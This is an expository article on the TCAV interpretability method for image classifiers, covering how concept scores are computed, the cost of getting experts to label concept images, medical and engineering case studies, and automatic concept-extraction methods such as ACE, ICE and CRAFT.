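# Testing with Concept Activation Vectors: the need for experts to name abnormal concepts and the cost of labelled images

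## How TCAV works and what its user must supply

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) explains the predictions of image classifiers by estimating how strongly the prediction of a class, such as "zebra", depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as "striped". A concept here is any property that a person can recognise and name. The user defines it with a set of images that show it, and TCAV uses these images to compute a score between 0 and 1. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method.

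When TCAV was introduced, the usual explanation for an image classifier was a saliency map, which weights each pixel of one picture by its importance to the prediction. Kim and colleagues objected that each map covers a single picture, so a person has to look through many of them before concluding anything about a class. They also objected that the user can't control which concepts the maps pick up. With TCAV, the user picks the concept and gets one number for the whole class. This creates the method's two main burdens, because somebody has to think of the concept and somebody has to find images of it.

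### From example images to a direction

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into a new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for a given image is called that layer's activations, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The top layer produces one number per class, called the logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. TCAV examines a trained network, called the target model, without changing it.

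The user chooses a concept $C$ and a layer $l$, then collects two sets of images: concept examples, which all show the concept, and random examples, which are drawn without regard to it. Together they form the probe dataset. The user runs both sets through the target model up to layer $l$ and records the activations there. A linear classifier, which is a much simpler model than the target, then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the side of the concept examples.

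TCAV can use several kinds of linear classifier. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) lists a linear support vector machine (the default in the original code), logistic regression, and a method that needs no training, which subtracts the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the resulting vectors are very similar.

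The linear classifier's accuracy on images held out from its training is a first check on the CAV. If the classifier cannot tell striped pictures from random ones, its boundary is close to arbitrary and so is the CAV. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the typical accuracy at 80 to 95 per cent. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, distinguish whether the network encodes a concept, which the accuracy shows, from whether the prediction uses it. For example, a skin-cancer model could encode whether a photograph contains a ruler without using that information in its prediction.

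### From a direction to a score

To find out about use, TCAV takes an image of the class, nudges its activations a tiny step along the CAV, and checks whether the logit of the class goes up or down. The rate of change is the conceptual sensitivity. With $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the part of the network that turns those activations into the logit of class $k$, Kim and colleagues define it as a directional derivative:

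$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

A computer evaluates the right-hand side. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ points in the direction where the logit rises fastest, and the dot product compares that direction with the CAV. Li points out in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, that the sign of the sensitivity depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. The sensitivity is positive, meaning that the concept favours the class, when the angle is below 90 degrees, and negative when it is above.

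One image gives one sensitivity. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. If class $k$ has $n_k$ images, and $n^{+}_{C,k,l}$ of them have a positive sensitivity, the score is

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n^{+}_{C,k,l}}{n_k}$$

A score near 1 means the concept pushes nearly every image of the class towards that class. A score near 0 usually means it pushes them away, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

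Suppose, for example, that the layer has only two activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the class has five images with the gradients in the left-hand column. The sensitivity for the first image is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a CAV of (0.8, 0.6), which is about 16 degrees away from the first.

| Gradient | Sensitivity, CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity, CAV (0.8, 0.6) |
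|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| (−2, 1) | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| TCAV score | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Even this small example shows two weaknesses of the score. It doesn't reflect the size of the sensitivities, so it would still be 0.6 if the first were 0.002 instead of 2.0. It can also change abruptly, because the second image's sensitivity is so close to zero that a modest turn of the CAV flips its sign and moves the score from 0.6 to 0.8.

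Schnoor and colleagues propose fixing both problems by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half. They multiply each sensitivity by a constant α, apply the cumulative normal distribution function, and average the results. With α set to 1, the toy scores become 0.67 and 0.63, a much smaller jump. The original count remains the standard definition.

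### Ruling out chance

In practice, the CAV's direction can change between runs because a different draw of random examples gives a different boundary. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a practitioner may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, with the same model and the same concept. Another danger is that a linear classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, so even a "concept" made of randomly chosen images yields a CAV and a score.

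Kim and colleagues deal with both problems by repetition. They train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random examples, and collect the scores. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The test is two-sided because a concept can count for or against a class. Because running several tests raises the risk of a false alarm, they also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

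Later guides test significance a little differently. Li recommends at least 10 random sets and compares the concept's scores with scores from CAVs trained on random images in place of concept examples, which avoids assuming that chance gives exactly 0.5. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an open-source library of explanation methods, makes the same comparison. Li also sets the number of hypotheses in the correction to the number of concepts under test. Using a long list of concepts to catch faults therefore reduces the statistical power of each test, as well as requiring more images. With 20 concepts, each must pass at 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

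In the zebra experiments of Kim and colleagues, the test usefully rejected "dotted", which had scored high at one layer. But a concept can also pass the test when hardly anyone would call it important. With 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.515 would pass easily.

The test also does not check that the CAV represents the concept on its label. Nicolson and colleagues trained a model on artificial images in which only triangles were red. For the class "striped triangles", "red" received a high score, as did "striped" and "triangle". The class definition did not include colour, and the model correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not use red. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had become entangled, and such entanglement can give a concept a high score because of a related concept, however many times the test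 is repeated.

Researchers still disagree about how best to use a fixed number of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the variance of the CAV shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of random examples, while the variance of the score often stops shrinking because of images near zero, like the second one in the table. They advise many runs with a modest number of random images each. Schnoor and colleagues respond that dividing the images among runs makes each CAV noisier, and prefer to compute one CAV from all the images and use their smooth count. With either method, more random images only make the CAV's direction more stable, and the direction it converges to still depends on the concept examples.

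### Comparing one concept with another

The user can also train the linear classifier on examples of one concept against examples of another, instead of against random images. Kim and colleagues introduced these relative CAVs for similar concepts such as brown hair and black hair, whose CAVs against random images will point in similar directions. With more than two concepts, the contrast set for "striped" is the dotted and meshed images together. The score then measures only whether moving from dots and mesh towards stripes favours the class. Many of the results in the 2017 paper are relative scores. This method requires a second set of labelled images in place of the random ones. A relative score also depends on the comparison concept, since "striped" could score high against "dotted" merely because dots count strongly against the class.

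### What the user brings

The Captum tutorial is a convenient inventory, because every input has to be on the disk before the code will run.

| Input | In Captum's zebra example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The list of concepts | striped, zigzagged, dotted | a person who can think of them |
| Concept examples | 120 images for each concept | a person who can recognise the concept |
| Random examples | four sets of 120 images from ImageNet | a random draw |
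| Images of the class | 50 photographs of zebras | class labels, which usually exist already |
| Layers | three layers of the network | some technical knowledge |

The choice of layer matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. Nicolson and colleagues found that "striped" appeared to favour the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer of a standard network, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity, and they advise testing several layers. A user can do this easily. Random examples are also easy to supply. Wenkmann and Garreau base their whole analysis on the fact that random examples can be drawn freely from a large unlabelled collection, while concept examples are costly to annotate. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples.

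How hard it is to collect concept examples depends on who can recognise the concept. Almost anybody can recognise stripes, and a search engine can find candidate images. Kim and colleagues used one to collect 30 pictures for each concept when they tested the class "dumbbell". Examples of medical concepts are harder to collect. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) could not analyse all of their disease-related concepts thoroughly, partly because they had too few examples and partly because experts may annotate the same lesion differently. They thought dermatologists would need an enormous amount of time to standardise the annotations. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of the field, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) name the preparation of concept labels and images as an issue with the original method.

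Even an easily collected set of examples needs checking, because the CAV represents whatever the examples have in common, including features the user didn't intend. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the photographs of chief executives showed many suits and ties.

Users may need experts to label the contrast images as well as the concept examples. Random images work as the contrast for stripes on zebras, but they can fail for subtle concepts within a narrow kind of image. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier on concepts that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. With random images of skin lesions as the contrast, the linear classifiers reached an accuracy of only 50 to 65 per cent, where guessing gives about 50. The team then replaced the random images with ones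 that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, and accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. But the CAVs for opposed concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were now often most similar to each other, probably because they shared a contrast set. The team concluded that neither version gave meaningful scores.

### Why an unlisted concept gets no score

The CAV, the conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score all carry the subscript $C$ because each is specific to one concept. TCAV cannot compute any of them until the user has chosen a concept and collected examples of it. It needs the examples to find the boundary, which gives the CAV, and it then multiplies the gradient by the CAV. The code that Kim and colleagues released takes the target class, the concepts and the layers as arguments, and scores only the concepts it receives.

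TCAV's output does not show whether the user has left out an important concept. Each score is a separate fraction computed for its own concept, so the scores don't have to add up to 1, and there is no remainder to indicate that something else influences the classifier. Suppose a zebra classifier responds mainly to a photographer's watermark that happens to appear on most zebra pictures. A user who tests "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" gets three scores, perhaps sensible ones, but none for the watermark. At best, the watermark could become entangled with a listed concept, as red did with triangles, and raise that concept's score. The user would then see a strange score attributed to the wrong concept.

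These requirements matter a great deal to a user who wants to know whether the model has any faults, but not much to one with a single specific hypothesis to check.

### What counts as an abnormal concept

Here, a concept is abnormal if its influence on a prediction would count as a fault in the model. The term covers three different cases.

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the training data without being a valid reason for the prediction. Kim and colleagues created one to test TCAV. They added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In the cleanest version of the data, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom, and in other versions a set proportion of the captions were wrong. They trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions, then removed the captions from the test pictures to see which networks had depended on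 them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the image concept scored high throughout. For cucumbers, the image concept's score rose with the networks' reliance on the image, which grew as the captions became less reliable. When fifty people were shown saliency maps from two of these networks, they identified the more important concept correctly 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. This is a good result for TCAV, but the researchers had added the captions themselves and so knew to include them as a concept to test.

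A trojan is a fault that an attacker plants on purpose by training the model to give an output the attacker has chosen whenever a trigger appears in the image. The model behaves normally otherwise. The abnormal concept is the trigger, which might be a small coloured square in one corner.

In the remaining case, the model gives a valid sign the wrong weight. A model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, was sensitive to aneurysms when it predicted the mild grade, although doctors associate them with a more severe one. A good model would still take aneurysms into account, but not in this way for the mild grade. Whether a concept is abnormal therefore depends on the class being predicted.

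The word "abnormal" can be confusing in medicine because doctors already use it for signs of disease. In the melanoma study by Nicolson and colleagues, the concepts included irregular streaks in a mole, which are abnormal to a dermatologist and which a melanoma classifier should respond to. They also included a ruler at the edge of the photograph, which has no clinical interest, so a classifier that responds to it has a fault. TCAV could not settle whether theirs had this fault, because the results at one layer suggested that the ruler counted towards melanoma and those at another suggested that it counted against. Streaks and rulers could both score 0.9, so the user cannot tell from the score alone whether the model is at fault. The user therefore has to exercise judgement twice, first in choosing which concepts to test and then, after seeing the score, in deciding whether the model should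 be sensitive to them.

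## The case for letting experts define the concepts

Kim and colleagues let users choose the concepts so that people who know a subject could test a classifier using the vocabulary of that subject. They saw this freedom as one of the method's main strengths. On this view, naming a concept and finding examples of it is worth the effort because every score then measures something that somebody had a reason to ask about.

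### A question in the language of the field

Kim and colleagues define an interpretation as a function $g: E_m \to E_h$. $E_m$ is the space of pixel values and activations in which a network works, and $E_h$ is the space of concepts that people recognise and think in. TCAV supplies a small part of this function for each concept that the user illustrates. Kim and colleagues admit that the function can never cover every human concept, so somebody has to choose which ones to include.

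"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" sets four goals for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The method should require little or no expertise in machine learning, accept any concept, even one that played no part in training, work on a finished model without retraining, and give one number for a whole class. The freedom to test new concepts on a finished model matters most to someone looking for faults. A hospital may be unable to retrain a classifier it has bought, and its doctors may become suspicious only after using it for a year. With TCAV, they can then collect images of whatever they suspect and test it. A concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from them, also gives explanations in the user's terms, but its builders have to choose and label the concepts before they train it.

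Kim and colleagues, for example, suspected that two widely used image networks were sensitive to gender and race, although neither had been a class label in training. Their tests showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". They also measured a link between ping-pong balls and people of a particular race, which other researchers had already noticed. Existing collections provided labelled photographs of faces, so the researchers mainly had to decide which concepts to test.

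da Silva, Arrais and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images*, extend the argument to medicine. They write that specialists can simply collect data on a disease and apply TCAV, without a deep understanding of neural networks.

### Diabetic retinopathy: a fault that a doctor could recognise

In the best-known medical example, from the original paper, a model used photographs of the back of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). Doctors grade the disease by looking for particular signs, and different signs are prominent at different grades. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts, computed relative scores for them, and discussed the results with a doctor.

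| Grade predicted | Concept | What doctors expect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | signs of advanced disease | relevant | high |
| 4 | a sign with no diagnostic value here | irrelevant | low |
| 1 | microaneurysms | typical of grade 1 | high |
| 1 | aneurysms | typical of grade 2 | relatively high |

At grade 4 the model agreed with the doctors. At grade 1 it responded to microaneurysms, as it should, but also to what Kim and colleagues call aneurysms, which are more common at grade 2. The model also often predicted grade 2 for patients with grade 1 disease. A doctor said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on aneurysms at grade 1.

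Without the third column of the table, nobody could tell that anything was wrong. An engineer might even take high scores for microaneurysms and aneurysms as good news, since the two signs have similar names and both belong to the disease. Only someone who knows which sign goes with which grade would see that the last score indicates a fault. The doctor could also say what she would change, in terms an engineer could act on.

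The score is only loosely connected to the model's errors. A high score at grade 1 means that a step towards "aneurysms" raises the logit for grade 1. That step could make the model predict grade 2 only if it raised the grade 2 logit by more, which the score does not measure. Taken literally, the doctor's remedy could even push more mild cases into grade 2, because it would remove some of the support for grade 1. Kim and colleagues did not alter the model to test this. The study shows that an expert can spot an oddity that accuracy figures would not explain, but it rests on one model and one doctor's opinion, and it doesn't establish the cause of the errors.

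### Skin lesions: agreement with dermatologists, and its price

The 2020 study *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* tested a much longer list of expert concepts. Lucieri and colleagues examined one network from a competition entry that ranked first at recognising melanoma in 2017. The network sorts images into melanoma, naevi (ordinary moles) and seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The concepts came from two public collections in which experts had marked the signs that dermatologists look for. The table shows some of these concepts and the number of images available for each.

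| Concept | What it suggests | PH² (200 images) | derm7pt (823 images used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | a harmless mole | 84 | 335 |
| Atypical pigment network | possible melanoma | 116 | 216 |
| Regular streaks | a harmless mole | not separated | 96 |
| Irregular streaks | melanoma | not separated | 237 |
| Regression structures | melanoma | 25 | 233 |
| Blue-whitish veil | melanoma | 36 | 182 |
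| Asymmetry in two axes | melanoma | 52 | not labelled |

The team trained 20 linear classifiers for each concept and compared their scores with those from 50 CAVs trained on randomly assigned labels. On derm7pt, all the concept classifiers beat the random ones. On PH², many did little better than chance, which the team attributed to the small number of examples. They dropped every concept whose classifier was less than 55 per cent accurate.

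The remaining scores were largely what a dermatologist would hope for. Signs of harmless moles counted towards "naevus" and against "melanoma", and signs of melanoma did the reverse. The results for seborrhoeic keratosis were less obvious, because most of the melanoma signs counted towards this harmless growth as well. Lucieri and colleagues cited a clinical study that had found dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures in such growths, so this association may be valid, although a layperson might call it a fault.

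This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The derm7pt concept images showed only moles and melanomas, and signs such as irregular streaks are more common on melanomas. A CAV for "irregular streaks" could therefore point partly towards melanoma in general, which would almost guarantee a high melanoma score. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes a design that reduces this risk by using only images of benign lesions in some of the concept sets. Nicolson and colleagues tested similar concepts on their own melanoma classifier and could not obtain meaningful scores.

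Lucieri and colleagues acknowledged that standardising annotations is laborious and that doctors disagree about the diagnosis, where a sign is and which sign it is. They still wanted more detailed labels, because a broad concept such as "streaks" gives only a rough idea of what the model has learned. Existing labels can at least be reused. The 2026 audit also used expert-marked concepts from derm7pt, with 60 images in each set.

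The researchers saw discovering concepts automatically as the logical next step, since it would save the experts work and might reveal unexpected biases. However, they had already ruled out one such method for their own study. It cuts images into segments and groups similar ones together. The signs on a skin lesion overlap too much to be separated this way, so the researchers still needed the experts' labels for these concepts.

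### Bearing faults: expertise without hand labelling

If experts can write a concept down as a rule, a computer can generate the examples, and the experts don't have to label them one by one. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, did this for networks that detect machinery faults from vibration signals. TCAV works the same way on these signals as it does on images.

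A ball bearing holds a ring of balls between an inner and an outer ring. If one of the rings has a defect, each ball that passes over it causes a small impact, and the machine vibrates briefly. Engineers can calculate how often this happens from the shape of the bearing. For a bearing with $n$ balls of diameter $d$, an overall diameter $D$, a contact angle $\alpha$ and a shaft turning $f_r$ times per second, the number of impacts per second is

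$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

Suppose a bearing has 9 balls, the shaft turns 30 times per second and $\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha$ is 0.2. A defect on the outer ring then causes 108 impacts per second, and one on the inner ring causes 162. The concept "vibrating at the outer-fault frequency" therefore has an exact definition.

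To produce concept examples, Decker and colleagues simulated a series of impacts at the right frequency, gave each impact a vibration that dies away, and added noise. They varied the other properties, such as how quickly the vibration fades. They made the contrast examples the same way but with a random impact frequency, so frequency was the only systematic difference between the two sets. This is far tighter control than photographs allow, and it makes the CAV unlikely to pick up an unintended feature, as the one for "CEO" did with pinstripes. Each run used 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, none of which needed labelling by hand.

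The method then revealed a probable weakness in one network. On recordings of bearings with realistic wear, about 80 per cent of the outer faults had a positive sensitivity to the correct frequency, while the score for inner faults was much lower. The network correctly identified 89 per cent of the outer faults but 60 per cent of the inner ones. Decker and colleagues concluded that it made too little use of the relevant physics when classifying inner faults. An engineer could respond by, for instance, checking how the training data represent inner faults, although a match between two scores and two accuracy rates in one network could be a coincidence.

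The team also used the scores to choose between models. On a different dataset, two networks had almost identical accuracy, but one was consistently more sensitive to the expected frequencies. They preferred that one because its reasoning appeared closer to what engineers know about bearings.

Even an exact concept doesn't guarantee that TCAV will work. Decker and colleagues tried five types of network, and the linear classifiers could clearly separate the concept from its contrast in only two of them. The others detected faults just as well on some of the data, so a network can evidently do this without representing the frequency in a form that TCAV can find. The approach also depends on having an equation, which physics provides for a damaged bearing but dermatology lacks for an irregular streak.

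### Brain recordings: one expert's labels

In medicine, simulation can replace only some of the labelling. In *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data* (2024), Brenner, Knispel and colleagues combined several sources of concepts to examine a network that classifies electroencephalograms (EEGs), or recordings of the brain's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal with about 85 per cent accuracy.

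Some concepts came from a public collection in which annotators had marked short events. Three kinds of event, including the sharp spikes typical of epilepsy, are signs of disease. Three others served as controls: eye movements, technical artefacts and ordinary background activity. Brenner and colleagues ran the test 100 times, each time with a new draw of 75 examples per concept. All three signs of disease had significant scores in all four layers tested. The controls had no significant influence in the earlier layers, but a few scored high in the later ones.

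The team then checked whether the results depended on who had supplied the labels. An experienced epilepsy specialist went through the recordings of 45 patients at their own hospital and marked the same kinds of event, apart from two that rarely occur there. This produced 443 excerpts covering four concepts. Spikes again scored consistently high, and the controls scored low overall. The result supports letting experts define the concepts, because one specialist's labels were enough to reproduce the main finding with patients and equipment from another hospital.

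Brenner and colleagues also defined concepts as frequency bands, first by filtering real recordings and then by simulating simple waves. Both methods gave significant scores for the same two slow bands. However, they warn that simulating realistic physiological signals is hard and takes knowledge of both medicine and signal processing.

Other concepts came from patient records, which required no medical labelling. Sex had no significant influence, but age did in some layers. Older patients were slightly more common in the training data, so the network could have learned a bias. However, the linear classifiers could barely separate the recordings of old and young patients, so the scores may mean very little.

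Cases like this one weaken the claim that users need no machine-learning expertise. Doctors can state the hypothesis and recognise the examples without it, but somebody has to notice when a CAV is too unreliable to use. In the bearing study, a user who skipped this check would have had scores for all five networks and no reason to distrust the scores for three of them. In practice, TCAV seems to need both an expert on the subject and an expert on the model.

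### Use in clinics by 2026

TCAV was still little used in routine medicine by 2026. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 studies of software that analyses digitised tissue slides. They concluded that TCAV "remains largely research-focused", and that pathologists and developers underuse concept-based methods because expert labels are expensive and vary between observers. Use was also low in medical imaging more broadly a few years earlier. Of the 32 studies selected for their 2023 survey, da Silva and colleagues list only two as using concept activation vectors, both on skin images.

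The cost of labels is probably not the only reason. Innani and colleagues note that regulators do not specify what evidence of explainability a developer must provide. They also cite a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology that classed explainability as recommended but not essential for AI-based tests. A company that can get its product approved without concept labels has little reason to pay for them.

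Innani and colleagues nevertheless recommend TCAV and related methods for routine diagnosis. A heatmap shows a pathologist where the model responded, but a pathologist wants to know why, for example that the model graded a tumour as aggressive because of dead tissue and a sieve-like arrangement of glands. To make such explanations trustworthy, they advise collecting concept examples from several hospitals, having several pathologists label them, measuring how far the pathologists agree, and testing control concepts that should have no influence. Most of these safeguards add to the experts' work, and their time is already the main expense.

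### If experts are scarce

Defenders of expert-defined concepts can argue that a specialist has to judge the result in any case. If an automatic method had found the "aneurysms" direction in the retinopathy model, somebody would still have had to recognise what it represented and know that it belonged to a different grade. This argument answers the objection that relying on specialists is too slow and expensive for most of the models that need checking.

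Innani and colleagues draw a distinction that supports this reply. They use "causal validity" for whether a feature influences the prediction, which a computer can test by changing the image and running the model again. They use "causability" for whether the explanation makes sense to a specialist, which requires pathologists to evaluate. If a model relies on the edge of a slide, an explanation that cites the edge could easily be causally valid but make no sense to a pathologist.

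The case for relying on experts is weaker for the slide edge, because almost anyone could see that it has nothing to do with cancer. Specialist judgement is essential when the model gives a genuine medical sign the wrong weight, as in the retinopathy study, but it matters much less for a watermark, a ruler or a coloured square.

Experts can supply the judgement without also doing the labelling. Reading a chart of a dozen scores takes much less time than going through the recordings of 45 patients. If simulation or some other method can supply good examples, experts can spend the time saved on deciding what to test and interpreting the scores. The reply is therefore an argument against doing without experts, but not against using less of their time.

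Experts can also overlook things, and Brenner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing concepts is subjective. An eye doctor can list the signs of retinopathy from memory, but this knowledge gives her no particular reason to suspect a mark that one clinic's camera left on the photographs.

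## The case for extracting concepts from the model automatically

If an eye doctor has no reason to suspect a camera mark, she won't collect images of it, and TCAV won't test it. Supporters of automatic extraction want a computer to find the concepts instead of a person. A trained classifier gives similar activations to things it treats alike, so a computer can search the activations for recurring patterns and use those as candidate concepts.

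In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argued that TCAV is poor at discovery because it can only test labelled concepts, while the space of possible concepts may be unlimited and people may pick the wrong ones. Their method, Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), keeps the TCAV score but extracts the concepts automatically. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, was one of ACE's four designers.

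### How ACE finds concepts

ACE needs a trained classifier and some images of one class. The team tried it on Inception-V3, a standard network trained on ImageNet, which is a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose 100 classes at random and took 50 images from each. For each class, ACE then works as follows:

1. A fast algorithm cuts every image into segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects, and textures or colours. Fifty images give about 7,250 segments.
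2. ACE brings each segment up to the size of a normal input, with grey filling around it, and runs it through the target model. The activations at a late layer give the segment a position in activation space.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the segments into 25 groups, so that segments with similar activations end up together.
4. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and discards the rest as outliers. It also deletes clusters that have very few members or come from only a few images.
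5. The segments left in a cluster serve as concept examples. ACE trains a CAV on them and computes the TCAV score in the usual way.

The fourth step is meant to remove clusters that arise by chance. Nearly every photograph of a police van shows asphalt, so ACE keeps the asphalt cluster. If one photograph happens to contain a lot of grass, the grass segments may also form a cluster, but ACE deletes it because it isn't typical of police van photographs.

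### Whether people recognise the clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts on 30 people. In the first test, each question showed six images, one of which did not belong with the others. People identified the odd image 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent of the time for Broden's hand-labelled concepts. Both figures are close to the maximum, so the test can't show that ACE is better, but its clusters were evidently about as uniform as the hand-labelled ones.

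In the second test, people compared four segments from one cluster with four random segments from the same class, and they picked the cluster as more meaningful 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56 per cent gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent gave one of the two most common words. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". This disagreement could matter in an audit, because a classifier that responds to faces has a different problem from one that responds to people in general.

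To check that the model depends on these concepts, the team removed them from 1,000 new images. With the five most important concepts removed, the model misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. The team also pasted segments of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the model still classified more than 80 per cent of these images correctly.

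ACE's most useful result for finding faults was in the basketball class, where it ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. Nobody had to suspect jerseys beforehand. However, this is a single discovery, and the researchers had no list of the network's real shortcuts, so they could not count how many ACE had missed.

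ACE also makes mistakes. It returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Some clusters made little sense to people, but none ranked among the five most important concepts for its class.

### Describing an image as a mixture of concepts

Clustering assigns each segment to one concept only, even if it shows both a jersey and a ball. It also throws a lot away. With 25 clusters of at most 40 segments, no more than 1,000 of the original 7,250 can survive. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced clustering with matrix factorisation to address both problems. Their method, ICE, places the activations for every position in every image in a matrix $V$ and approximates it as a product of two smaller ones:

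$$V = SP + U, \qquad S \ge 0, \quad P \ge 0$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept direction, and $S$ gives the amount of each concept at each position. A patch can therefore be mostly jersey and partly ball. The matrix $U$ contains what the concepts do not capture.

The remainder, $U$, is an advantage of ICE that TCAV lacks. A user can drop $U$, run the approximate activations through the rest of the network, and see how much the predictions change. With 30 or more concepts per class, a classifier built on the approximation was 2 to 5 per cent less accurate than the original. A large drop in accuracy would indicate that the concepts are incomplete, but not what is missing.

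Concepts found by factorisation were not much easier to understand than those found by clustering. Zhang and colleagues asked 157 people to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts. Across three combinations of network and dataset, their average accuracy was 74, 63 and 81 per cent with factorisation and 66, 45 and 79 per cent with clustering. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

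*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also used factorisation, but it searched the images that the model assigns to a class, rather than those whose correct label is the class, as ACE does. This includes images the model gets wrong, because the errors may reveal a bias. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced this to two concepts that the researchers interpreted as dirt and ski trousers, both common in pictures of people shovelling snow.

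CRAFT differs from ACE in three other ways. It uses rectangular crops, which avoids the grey filling. If a concept is hard to interpret, the user can split it into more specific ones by taking the 10 per cent of crops that show it most strongly and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It repeatedly multiplies the amount of every concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each one.

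Fel and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. Each score below is the accuracy of people who had seen explanations divided by the accuracy of people who had not, so 1 means no benefit. Grad-CAM is a widely used type of heatmap.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf (biased classifier) | Types of leaf | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
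| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The first column matters most here, because the task was to work out a bias in the classifier. People with the full version of CRAFT predicted the classifier's decisions correctly about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for people without explanations. ACE helped much less than CRAFT did, and less than an ordinary heatmap. On the foxes, which the researchers chose as an example of complex failures, people did worse with any of these explanations than with none.

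### Whether the concepts account for the prediction

People can find a set of concepts convincing even if it misrepresents the model. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, tested how well extracted concepts reproduce a model's output. They estimate the logit of class $i$ directly from the explanation:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

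Here $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its stated importance for the class. Kumar and Ahuja compare these estimates with the model's actual output for all classes, as both logits and probabilities. They argue that a reader has to do this simple sum mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction.

They first checked their measure, which runs from 0 to 1. An explanation copied from the weights of the model's last layer should have no error, and it scored 0. An explanation made of random concepts should have a large error, and it scored 0.883. The measure that Zhang and colleagues had used for ICE failed a related check, because it gave a perfect score even when the importances were random.

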